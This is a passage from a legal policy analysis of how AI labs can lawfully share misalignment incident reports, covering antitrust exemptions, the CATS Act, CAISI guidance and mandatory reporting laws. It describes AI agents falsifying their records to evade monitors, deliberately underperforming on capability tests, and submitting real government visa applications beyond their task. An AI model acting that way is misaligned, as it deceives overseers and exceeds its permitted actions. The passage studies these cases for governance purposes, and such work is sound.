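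The Division reviews only proposed conduct, so a lab cannot use the process to clear an exchange that has already happened. The process can also be too slow for an urgent warning. The Division has aimed to answer requests about information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the documents, and some reviews have taken longer. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days, which shows that they can work faster when they make it a priority.

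Labs could best use a letter to get a procedure cleared before anyone needs it. Several labs could submit a template based on the sample report, with the cost, launch date and customers' names removed, and rules on who may read it. They could ask the Division to confirm that members may discuss a fault in an unreleased model as long as they do not discuss the model's abilities or its release. This would address the restriction on future products in the EPRI letter. The Division normally publishes the request and its answer, so labs outside the group could copy the procedure.

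In September 2026, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Antitrust Division, said that lab employees with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. A meeting gives no protection by itself, but labs could use it to find out what the Division wants in a formal request. It is unclear whether any lab has accepted the offer.

A business review letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and the Department's "present" intentions can change with its leadership. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the Division's head stepped down in February and that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to the post in July. Still, the Department described the EPRI letter's analysis as "very current" in 2014, fourteen years and two changes of president after the letter was written.

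The FTC offers advisory opinions. The Commission answers questions that are new or of significant public interest, and its staff may answer others. If a company relies in good faith on a Commission opinion that is later withdrawn, the Commission will not proceed against it for past conduct, provided the company stops promptly. Staff opinions do not bind the Commission. The process can work for exchanges between rivals. In 2013, FTC staff told a group of money-transfer companies that their information exchange was unlikely to harm competition and might help protect consumers.

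The labs may have trouble getting advice from the FTC now. The FTC ordinarily declines to advise on conduct that it or another agency is already investigating, and it has an open inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. If that inquiry covers how labs handle incidents, the staff could refuse to answer. The Department of Justice is the better choice for now.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

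Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competitors cooperate under an agreement that the President initiates for national defense. A company that follows the agreement has a defense against antitrust claims unless its purpose was to violate the antitrust laws. According to a primer published on Mondaq, this protection is stronger than the Cooperative Research Act's. But no published court decision has tested how far the Section 708 defense extends.

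The government controls the process. An agreement cannot take effect until the Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds that it is necessary for a national-defense objective and that no less restrictive alternative could reasonably achieve that objective. The sponsoring agency must announce the meetings and normally hold them in public, and the government must ordinarily publish the agreement. The Attorney General reports on the agreement to Congress and the President every year. Meetings can be closed for national-defense or confidentiality reasons, and labs would certainly request this before discussing a weakness that attackers could exploit.

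The second Trump administration has used Section 708 twice. One agreement lets nuclear-fuel companies coordinate on building capacity, from mining to reprocessing. In June 2026, President Trump authorized the Secretary of War to set up agreements that let munitions makers share information about their supply chains and plan for shortages. These companies need to coordinate production, which is much riskier under antitrust law than describing a technical fault.

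Setting up an agreement takes months even in an emergency. In May 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on a voluntary agreement for pandemic medical supplies, and the agreement took effect in August. Once in place, however, an AI agreement would let its members exchange reports without a new approval each time.

National defense includes the protection of critical infrastructure, so a program on agents that can break into computer systems could qualify. The sample incident alone almost certainly could not. It would also be hard to show that no less restrictive alternative exists, because labs can probably share most of the report lawfully without an exemption. Section 708 is more suitable if the government wants labs to coordinate their response to a serious threat, for example by repairing the same weakness in a fixed order. It also lets a company raise a defense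 if it breaks a contract predominantly because of emergency action under an agreement.

Section 708 gives a lab no protection until the Attorney General approves an agreement. A voluntary accord with the White House, such as the one six companies signed in September 2026, does not provide this protection unless it goes through the same process.

### The inquiry into new collaboration guidelines

In February 2026, the FTC and the Department of Justice opened a joint inquiry into replacing the withdrawn 2000 collaboration guidelines. They asked which topics and technologies, such as information sharing, needed guidance. Comments were due by April 24. Ferguson, the FTC chair, said the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies planned to base any new guidance on the 2000 guidelines.

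Those who have commented publicly disagree about how much certainty labs should get. ICLE wants the agencies to restore their safe harbors, while the group of state attorneys general opposed exceptions for particular industries. These positions are compatible if the new guidelines contain general rules that also cover AI. But the leading labs are probably too large for a safe harbor based on market share, so they would benefit more from a worked example. In it, one lab would tell another what caused a training failure, without mentioning prices, costs or launch plans, and the agencies would explain why they would not object.

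There is less disagreement about whether such sharing is lawful. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the antitrust laws do not prohibit it. Woodward, who serves President Trump, also suggested that existing law was sufficient. Officials of both administrations agree on the point that matters most for incident reports, but they made these remarks in a podcast and at an event in New York, and a general counsel would much rather cite a published document.

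The agencies do not appear to have published draft or final guidelines by early December 2026. On July 1, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revisiting the old guidelines. In September, Woodward said the Department was considering guidance specifically on AI safety and alluded to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. On November 17, the Chamber was still asking its contributors whether safety cooperation between AI companies required clearer guidance.

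A short statement modeled on that one could appear sooner than complete guidelines because it would cover only one kind of information. The agencies would have to adapt the reasoning, since a misalignment incident reveals something about the lab's own product, whereas a threat signature reveals something about an attacker. The agencies would need to say how much a lab may disclose about an unreleased model, and whether a warning still counts as technical when it explains how the sender trains its models. Private lawsuits would remain possible even with a clear answer, but plaintiffs would find it harder to portray an ordinary technical warning as suspicious.

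### The routes compared

None of these routes protects a lab under European or British competition law. In the table, "technical core" means fields 1 and 4 to 7 of the sample report, with an outline of the fix but not its cost.

| Route | What the lab must do | Protection | Time needed | Does the technical core qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement | Keep the exchange technical | Reassurance from two federal agencies | None | Probably, by analogy |
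| CISA 2015 | Share for a cybersecurity purpose and remove unrelated personal data | Antitrust exemption and dismissal of lawsuits over the sharing | None, while the Act is in force | Mostly; the suspected cause is uncertain |
| Cooperative Research Act | Sign a written agreement and notify both agencies | Rule of reason and single damages | File within 90 days of signing | Yes, within a standing program |
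| Business review letter | Submit the plan before starting | The Department's present enforcement intentions | Usually months | Probably, as a template |
| FTC advisory opinion | Submit the plan before starting | Some protection from the FTC, stronger if the Commission itself replies | Usually months | Probably, unless the FTC's inquiry gets in the way |
| Section 708 | Join an agreement that the government sponsors and approves | Defense against antitrust claims | Months | Only within a national-defense program |

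## The Schiff–Banks bill and the dispute over an antitrust exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or CATS Act, is a U.S. Senate bill modeled on CISA 2015. It would exempt AI companies from the antitrust laws when they exchange information about certain security risks or agree to delay or limit AI to reduce those risks. The bill would cover a lab's warning about a model that broke into a system, which CISA 2015 already protects well, and a warning about a model that deceived its evaluators, which CISA 2015 protects much less. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill as S. 5105 on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill in the House the same day.

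Most of the public dispute has been about agreements to delay AI. A lab that only wants to warn its rivals about an incident would rely on the part of the bill about exchanging information, which has drawn much less criticism.

### The six covered risks

The exemption applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". Section 2(6) defines this as the potential for any of six problems, at any stage from development to release:

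- (A) China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity that one of them controls, steals, distills, weaponizes, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- (B) AI substantially helps someone to develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- (C) AI disrupts or damages critical infrastructure, or takes it out of its operators' control, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
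- (D) AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee or control it.
- (E) AI autonomously improves the capabilities of AI, creating a substantial risk of one of the problems in (A) to (D).
- (F) AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of one of the other problems or benefits one of the four countries.

Most misalignment incidents would fall under (D). It protects the ability of developers, users, auditors and government bodies to "oversee, evaluate, monitor, control, contain, restrict access to, disable, or terminate" a model. It lists "unauthorized, deceptive, evasive, or malicious activity" only as examples of how a model may reduce that ability, so a lab would not have to prove that its model meant to deceive anyone.

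The definition covers near misses because it concerns the *potential* for harm. It also includes the ability to evaluate a model, so it should cover a model that deliberately does badly on a capability test. That behavior probably does not count as a cyber threat under CISA 2015. A model that merely flatters its users would not qualify under the definition.

The main limit is the word "substantially". A plaintiff could argue that the agent in the sample report did not substantially reduce the lab's oversight, because an engineer with a second log caught the tampering. The lab could reply that its automated monitor missed it, and that the next agent might tamper where nobody keeps a second log. The lab has the better argument, since the definition does not require that oversight failed.

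The bill's clause on oversight appeared in the same words in two earlier versions of the exemption. Latta offered one for the House's annual defense bill in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), and Schiff and Banks offered the other for the Senate's defense bill on July 13, according to the Congressional Record. The bill moved foreign theft from fifth to first in the list of risks and added distillation to that item.

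### Sharing a warning and agreeing to delay a model

Section 3(a)(1) would allow two or more "non-Federal entities" to exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk, in good faith and only to deal with that risk. These entities include labs, outside evaluators and non-profits such as the Frontier Model Forum. They would not have to notify the government or wait for approval. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so a lab could send a rival the code for its tamper-proof record or lend it an engineer.

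Section 3(a)(2) would allow companies to agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI if their only purpose is to reduce covered risks. Before they start, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill sets no maximum length for the delay and no waiting period, so companies could begin as soon as they have sent the notice.

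A one-page summary by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, says that companies must notify the Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for agreements to delay or limit AI. A lab that relied on the summary might think it had to notify the government before warning a rival about a faulty grader.

A lab that reads a rival's warning and decides alone to postpone its launch needs only the protection of section 3(a)(1). If the two labs promise each other to wait, they need section 3(a)(2) and must notify the Department first. Engineers could make such a promise by accident if, on a call about a grader, one of them says "we'll wait if you will". Labs would be wise to keep anyone with authority over launch dates off such calls.

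The bill became more favorable to the labs in the five weeks before its introduction. Latta's June amendment required notice to both the Federal Trade Commission and the Attorney General, and either could seek an injunction. The July 13 amendment removed the Commission's role. Both amendments withdrew the exemption if the government itself determined that companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", whereas under the bill the Attorney General would have to persuade a court. The amendments exempted only the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, but the bill exempts the agreement itself.

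### What a lab would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a lab invoking it would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill allows. CISA 2015 requires courts to dismiss a qualifying lawsuit promptly, but the CATS Act has no such provision. A court usually cannot accept an affirmative defense at the start of a case unless the complaint contains the necessary facts. The plaintiff might therefore get to search the lab's emails for other motives before the judge ruled on the exemption.

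The lab could still use its ordinary defenses. A plaintiff would first have to show that the exchange violated antitrust law, which would be difficult if the lab had shared a description of a faulty grader. The lab would probably win on that point without needing the exemption. The bill would therefore be a backup defense for technical warnings, though it could reassure a nervous lawyer.

The bill's "exclusive purpose" test allows other purposes if they account for no more than "an insubstantial part of the relevant action". The best argument for sharing under existing law is that it lets several labs build better products, but a lab that made this argument would be supplying evidence of a commercial purpose. The lab could answer that its purpose was to keep control of its models and that better products were a result of the exchange. A record of that purpose from the time of the exchange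 would help.

The test also gives a lab a strong reason to edit its reports. The June version applied the test to the use of the information, and the July 13 amendment applied it to the information or assistance itself, but the bill refers to the "action". If a court treated sending the whole sample report as one action, the costs, launch date and customers' names might be substantial enough for the lab to lose its protection for the technical fields too.

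A lab that receives information gets the exemption only if it uses the information for a covered security purpose and has reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The bill does not define these controls, but access limits and a log of who read the report would be an obvious start. Correcting a grader should count as a security use even if the lab's agent also becomes better at coding, since the controls only have to *limit* other uses. The sender keeps its protection even if the recipient breaks these rules. But in a reciprocal scheme every member is also a recipient, so every member would need the controls.

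Under Section 3(d), the exemption for sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The equivalent list in CISA 2015 also includes customer lists and information about future competitive planning. The sponsors have not publicly explained the omission, but one likely reason is that labs need to compare suspicious customer accounts to catch a company that copies their models. The omission removes a clear rule that a lawyer could have pointed to, but it does not make sharing customers' names or launch dates safe, because the exchange must still relate to a covered risk and be solely for a security purpose.

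The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption would not block such an order if the labs failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase covered AI risks overall. For example, a joint pause might let a Chinese developer take the lead, or labs might circulate an unrepaired weakness so widely that attackers learned of it. Private plaintiffs could not use the increased-risk ground.

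### The sample report under the bill

The table applies section 3(a)(1) to each field of the sample report, on the assumption that the tampering is a covered risk.

| Field | Would the exemption apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the model did | Yes | Describes deception that weakened the lab's oversight |
| 2. Model and training stage | Probably | Tells others when to look, but hints at a launch |
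| 3. Capability scores | Uncertain | Help to evaluate the risk, but also reveal a rival's next product |
| 4. Task, environment and vendor | Yes, as a warning | Labs still could not agree to boycott the vendor |
| 5. Suspected cause in training | Yes | Helps others to analyze and prevent the risk |
| 6. How it was caught | Yes | Helps others to identify the risk |
| 7. Which safeguard failed | Yes | Helps others to repair their own monitors |
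| 8. The fix and its cost | The fix, but not the cost | Section 3(d) excludes cost information |
| 9. Effect on the release date | No | Does not help a rival to reduce the risk |
| 10. Customers affected | No | The lab found no tampering in their work |

The bill adds the most protection for information about the suspected cause. CISA 2015 may not protect it, because that law covers only information *necessary* to describe or identify a cyber threat. The CATS Act covers information *relating to* a risk, for purposes that include analysis and prevention, so an explanation of the faulty grader would clearly qualify. The release date could become relevant if the labs were negotiating a joint delay, but they would then have to rely on section 3(a)(2) and meet its notice requirement.

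The bill does much less to address confidentiality. It exempts notices of a planned delay from freedom-of-information requests and allows the Department to use them only in connection with an injunction. Customers waiting for the product might therefore never learn that the labs had agreed to delay it. Notices under the Cooperative Research Act, by contrast, are public.

An incident report that one lab sends to another gets no such protection. A recipient that uses a trade secret to improve its product may lose its antitrust exemption, but the bill gives the sender no right to sue. The sender would still need a confidentiality agreement and, if its contract with the vendor covered the test environment, the vendor's consent. The bill also would not stop an injured customer from using the report as evidence that the lab knew of the fault. If a lab voluntarily sent it to a government agency,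 the bill would not protect the report from disclosure, because the lab had not proposed a delay.

### The case for the exemption

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defense against China. Schiff's one-page summary says that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It argues that developers see such attacks first, but that legal uncertainty discourages them from working together on threat assessments, testing and safeguards. It also says that existing law protects sharing information about cyber threats but not about AI threats. The last claim is somewhat overstated, because CISA 2015 can already protect warnings about an AI model that attacks a computer system.

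Loss of control is a secondary theme in the bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists responses to "loss of operational control over advanced AI systems" last among the bill's four uses. The clause on oversight is broader than that phrase, because it also covers a model that deceives an evaluator while its developer still has full control.

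Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI made the argument most relevant to incident reports. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) quotes him as saying that when companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This argument works whether or not labs really fear antitrust law, because the exemption would reassure labs that do and expose the excuse of any that don't. But labs could still cite trade secrets or contracts, and the bill would not require them to share anything.

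Schiff's office listed fourteen endorsers of the bill, and Google is the only frontier developer among them. The others include AI safety groups, conservative policy institutes, trade associations and Health-ISAC, through which hospitals and other health organizations share security warnings. Health-ISAC argued that the bill would also protect critical infrastructure that depends on AI.

Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division earlier in Trump's second term, also supports the bill. She acknowledged that information sharing between rivals can harm competition but called this exemption "well crafted" to limit the danger. Her support matters because she has no obvious interest in weakening the laws she used to enforce. However, her statement addressed coordinating defenses against foreign adversaries, and she did not say whether she supports agreements between labs to delay their models.

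### Amodei's request and the objections to joint slowdowns

In September, Amodei called for slower development and a narrow antitrust waiver to let labs discuss slowing down. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that development should slow, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). OpenAI did not think a waiver was necessary. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

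Much of what Amodei wanted was already in the bill. Labs worried about AI that improves itself could notify the Department under risk (E) and agree to limit training. A general promise to slow down would be harder to fit under the bill, because the notice must identify a specific risk. The labs' requests may also have gone further than the bill. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption could be seen as narrow if it covered only the pace of development, or as broad because it could still affect every product the labs sell.

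According to Mondaq, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was objecting to the combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption when he spoke of "moat-digging". An agreement to slow down does not by itself protect the leading labs, because a competitor outside the agreement can use the time to catch up. But if those labs also obtain regulations that small companies cannot afford to follow, the outsiders may have to slow down too. Ferguson's concern is a serious one for a joint slowdown, but it has little to do with a warning about a faulty grader, which helps a competitor that receives it.

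Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse and direct their criticism at joint control of the pace of AI. Their essay also proposes a way to organize safety talks between labs until Washington provides "real leadership", so they do not reject all such talks.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Commission under President Biden, argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective AI products and contain no exception for AI. If she is right, the government could act against an unsafe product without the labs' help, but labs would still need a way to learn of faults that only another lab has found. The threat of liability for defective products can also make labs reluctant to describe their failures.

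### Whether incident sharing needs an exemption

Jonathan Kanter, Khan's counterpart at the Justice Department, said AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. But he and Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division in September, both thought existing law allows legitimate safety collaboration. If they are right, section 3(a)(1) is mostly unnecessary, and labs with doubts could accept Woodward's offer of a meeting.

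Their assurances are reasonable for the technical core of the sample report, but neither official can promise how a private plaintiff or a state attorney general will act. Unlike new guidance, an exemption would bind private plaintiffs and, for the most part, the states. Mondaq notes that an agency may interpret an existing exemption, as the Commission did for workers' organizing in January 2025, but cannot create a new one. Enforcers have reason to prefer guidance because it leaves them free to change their approach as the industry changes.

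Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the biggest AI companies, according to PYMNTS. This concern applies to incident sharing because the bill does not require a sharing group to admit small labs or send them urgent warnings. An excluded lab could still sue over a boycott, but it would first have to know that the group had left it out of something important. Congress could reduce this problem by making open membership a condition of the exemption.

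A list of covered risks could also make some sharing less likely. If a model gives users dangerously false medical advice without evading any oversight, a warning about it might fall outside all six categories. The warning would probably still be lawful, but a cautious lawyer might treat everything outside the list as forbidden. The bill could prevent this by stating that it does not make any other exchange unlawful. Section 3(d) instead preserves lawsuits over conduct that the bill does not exempt.

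In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a survey asking antitrust experts what the law should do if competing AI companies agree that safety requires "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". The experts could choose between no exemption, and an exemption or guidance. Because the question was about rollouts, their answers should not be read as a verdict on incident sharing.

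The Chamber reported that most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Two suggested business review letters, and one of them asked for prompt replies and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another respondent preferred guidance partly because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber chose the contributors and published their answers without names, so the survey shows which arguments specialists find persuasive but not how common each view is.

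The respondent who found guidance easier to amend also worried that agencies and courts would start weighing safety against harm to competition, which the Supreme Court arguably forbade in *Professional Engineers*. That worry is a good reason not to leave joint slowdowns to the courts, but a weaker reason to oppose an exemption, because the Court wrote in the same ruling that arguments about the dangers of competition belong before Congress, which may exempt a particular industry. If labs should ever be free to agree on a pause, a statute is the most secure way to allow it, since guidance cannot stop a private plaintiff from arguing that the pause is illegal per se.

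Labs can probably exchange technical warnings lawfully without section 3(a)(1), though the provision would do little harm to competition. They would have great difficulty defending a joint slowdown without section 3(a)(2), which is also the target of the main objections to the bill. Passing only section 3(a)(1) would avoid most of the published objections, but it would leave labs without their best protection for an emergency pause.

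### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Congress had not enacted the CATS Act by December 5, 2026. In late July, AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) listed introduction as the Senate bill's only action, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it since.

Sources conflict on whether senators secured an exemption in the defense bill. Gold (2026) wrote in September that they "had secured" a narrow one earlier in the year, but the article's headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, mentions only an attempt. The Congressional Record supports the headline. Schiff and Banks submitted their amendment on July 13, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for later consideration but neither adopted nor rejected. The vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed the next day. Senators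 may have agreed privately to include the exemption, but the full Senate had not approved it.

The House passed its own defense bill on July 22. Latta introduced the separate CATS Act a day later, which suggests that the House bill did not include his June amendment, though sponsors sometimes pursue the same proposal in two bills at once.

In early December, negotiators were still working on a final defense bill, so they could add the exemption. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported that lawmakers hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year. If the bill includes an exemption, the wording may come from the July 13 amendment instead of the CATS Act. In that case, the Attorney General could remove a lab's protection by determining that the lab had acted in bad faith, without first convincing a court. If Congress passes neither version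 before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill.

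## Government clearinghouses and AI safety institutes as intermediaries

A lab that does not want to share an incident with its rivals directly could report it to a public body instead. If that body acted as a clearinghouse, its staff would remove details that identify the lab or expose its business, then send the lesson to every other lab. The Frontier Model Forum could do the same privately, but only for its six members. A public body can also reach labs that belong to no industry group, and a legislature can require labs to report to that body and protect what they report.

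Several public bodies in the United States and Europe already take incident reports or are preparing to. Most of the work has gone into getting information from labs to governments, and very little into sharing the lessons with other labs.

### What an intermediary does to the antitrust risk

Suppose the lab in the sample report sends all ten fields to a federal agency. The agency deletes the costs, the launch date and the customers' names, then advises every other lab to check whether its monitors rely on a record that the monitored agent can change. Employees of rival labs never speak to one another, so they cannot end up discussing prices or promising to delay a launch. If a statute requires the report, the lab is obeying the law and needs no understanding with its competitors. The other labs get only technical advice, which would probably pass the rule of reason even if it came directly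 from a rival.

But the agency's involvement does not make the exchange immune from antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' approval gave the companies no immunity unless Congress had authorized it. Therefore, if an official carelessly passed on a launch date, the official's involvement would not protect labs that used the date to coordinate. If the scheme were voluntary and each lab joined because the others did, a plaintiff could also argue that the labs had agreed among themselves, with the agency as the hub. Only a statute can rule out such claims, as CISA 2015 does for sharing cyber threat information.

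An agency also has less freedom than a lab to pass on trade secrets. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose, without legal authority, secrets they learn at work. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep the company's data confidential and then discloses the data or uses it to benefit a competitor. Without the lab's consent or a statute authorizing disclosure, officials would have to cut any technical detail that might be a secret, including some that another lab's engineers need.

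### CAISI and the federal guidance of October 2026

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the American body best placed to do this work. It tests models and writes guidance, and has no power to punish labs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that it is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because a recent executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

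The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements mainly concern testing. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and reported them to OpenAI, which wrote that it had fixed them within one business day. The public descriptions of the agreements don't mention any requirement for labs to tell CAISI about incidents they discover themselves, or for CAISI to warn other labs.

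CAISI's role in incidents comes from the US AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan directed NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry to include AI in existing incident response standards, according to *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon's slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop. On October 16, 2026, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for labs that train or test AI agents.

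The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the means of human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that actions caused by an outside attacker, such as one who hides instructions in a document the agent reads, do not count as uninstructed. The definition therefore covers the incidents that the Forum's published examples mostly leave out. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

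The agent in the sample report took a forbidden step and falsified its record, so it probably caused a full control incident even though the lab caught it in time. The agencies use "near-miss" only for an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one, such as an agent trying and failing to edit its record. This is narrower than the usual meaning, an incident that did no harm. The difference matters little in practice because the guidance asks labs to report both incidents and near-misses.

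After making any report the law requires, a lab is encouraged to send information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and to a center at the NSA. The agencies want this information to focus on the unsanctioned action and the explanation for it, which would include the suspected cause (field 5). The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs and an after-action report, so a lab that follows them will have better evidence to share.

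The agencies' plans for using the reports are much less clear. The guidance advises labs to pass lessons to affected parties and to others in their supply chain, such as outside evaluators, but does not appear to commit the government to circulating lessons among labs. NIST plans a "community of interest" that would exchange lessons learned, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This community could get lessons back to the labs, but if rival labs met there to discuss their own failures, they would have some of the direct contact that an intermediary is supposed to avoid.

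The guidance also cannot give a report legal protection. National Law Review, which notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, recommends that companies consider having lawyers direct their investigations. That may protect a company in court, but engineers at other labs could get a later and less candid account of the incident.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research body within the government's technology department. It tests leading models under voluntary arrangements with labs and has no statutory power to demand incident reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes it as a source of trusted expertise for American policymakers too.

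An institute that tests many labs' models can find a weakness without waiting for anyone to report it. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 presented findings from tests of more than thirty models, mostly without naming them. The Institute found jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and these worked across a wide range of harmful requests. This is close to what a clearinghouse does, because each lab learned that the problem was general without having to disclose its own weakness to a competitor.

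Testing cannot replace incident reports, though, because a tester sees only what the model does during the test. The tampering in the sample report happened in training, and an engineer found it by comparing internal logs, so the Institute would learn of it only if the lab chose to report it.

The lab would then have to consider Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which applies to the Institute as part of a government department. The Act exempts information given in confidence if disclosing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. It also exempts information whose disclosure would harm commercial interests, but officials must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. A lab could not be certain that the second exemption would keep its account of a dangerous failure private.

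### The AI sharing center, Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force

The AI Action Plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share intelligence about AI security threats among critical industries such as power and banking. Many of these industries already have similar centers. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI-ISAC with help from CAISI and the national cyber director's office. As of December 5, 2026, the Department does not appear to have announced the center's opening. The center is meant to protect companies that use AI or face attacks involving it, and very few of them would find a lab's account of a faulty grader useful.

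The government has opened a different clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly, according to Gold's July 2026 article, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that Gold Eagle collects reports, checks them, removes duplicates, and sends the validated results to software makers and infrastructure operators. If the agent in the sample report had exploited a flaw in widely used logging software, Gold Eagle could have warned everyone who used that software. But a training program that rewards falsified records is not a flaw in a product that other companies run, and no software maker can patch it.

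None of the reported terms of the White House accord of September 2026 requires a company to disclose an incident to the government or to other labs. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the one-page text includes controls, audits and a promise to meet regularly on standards and best practices. Companies might disclose incidents at those meetings, but the accord cannot exempt the meetings from antitrust law.

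The task force that was announced a few days later has taken up incidents directly. Its first case came from Anthropic, which disclosed in October that a model it was testing had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. According to Hoefer, Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and the task force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

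Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build the reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The task force's charter reportedly raises the question of whether to make such notices a legal duty (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The task force's 120 days run until mid-February 2027. In its account of a November 12 meeting, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes talks about how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, which suggests that the task force was also considering reports from victims.

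Labs have reason to be careful about what they report to this system. One of the task force's leaders is Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission has an open inquiry into several labs. The White House has also restricted individual models. According to Gold, it imposed an export-control ban on Anthropic, later lifted, and asked OpenAI to limit a release. A lab that reports a near miss in an unreleased model therefore gives evidence to people who might delay the launch. The delay may be justified, but the prospect of it discourages labs from reporting doubtful cases early.

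### Mandatory reports in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident." Arnold and Llerena write that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk."

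Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in at Hugging Face met this definition. When they wrote, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and the incident had caused no injury and limited financial loss. METR later found that agents had falsified parts of their records, which makes the deception easier to prove but does not settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. OpenAI was then developing a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment incidents.

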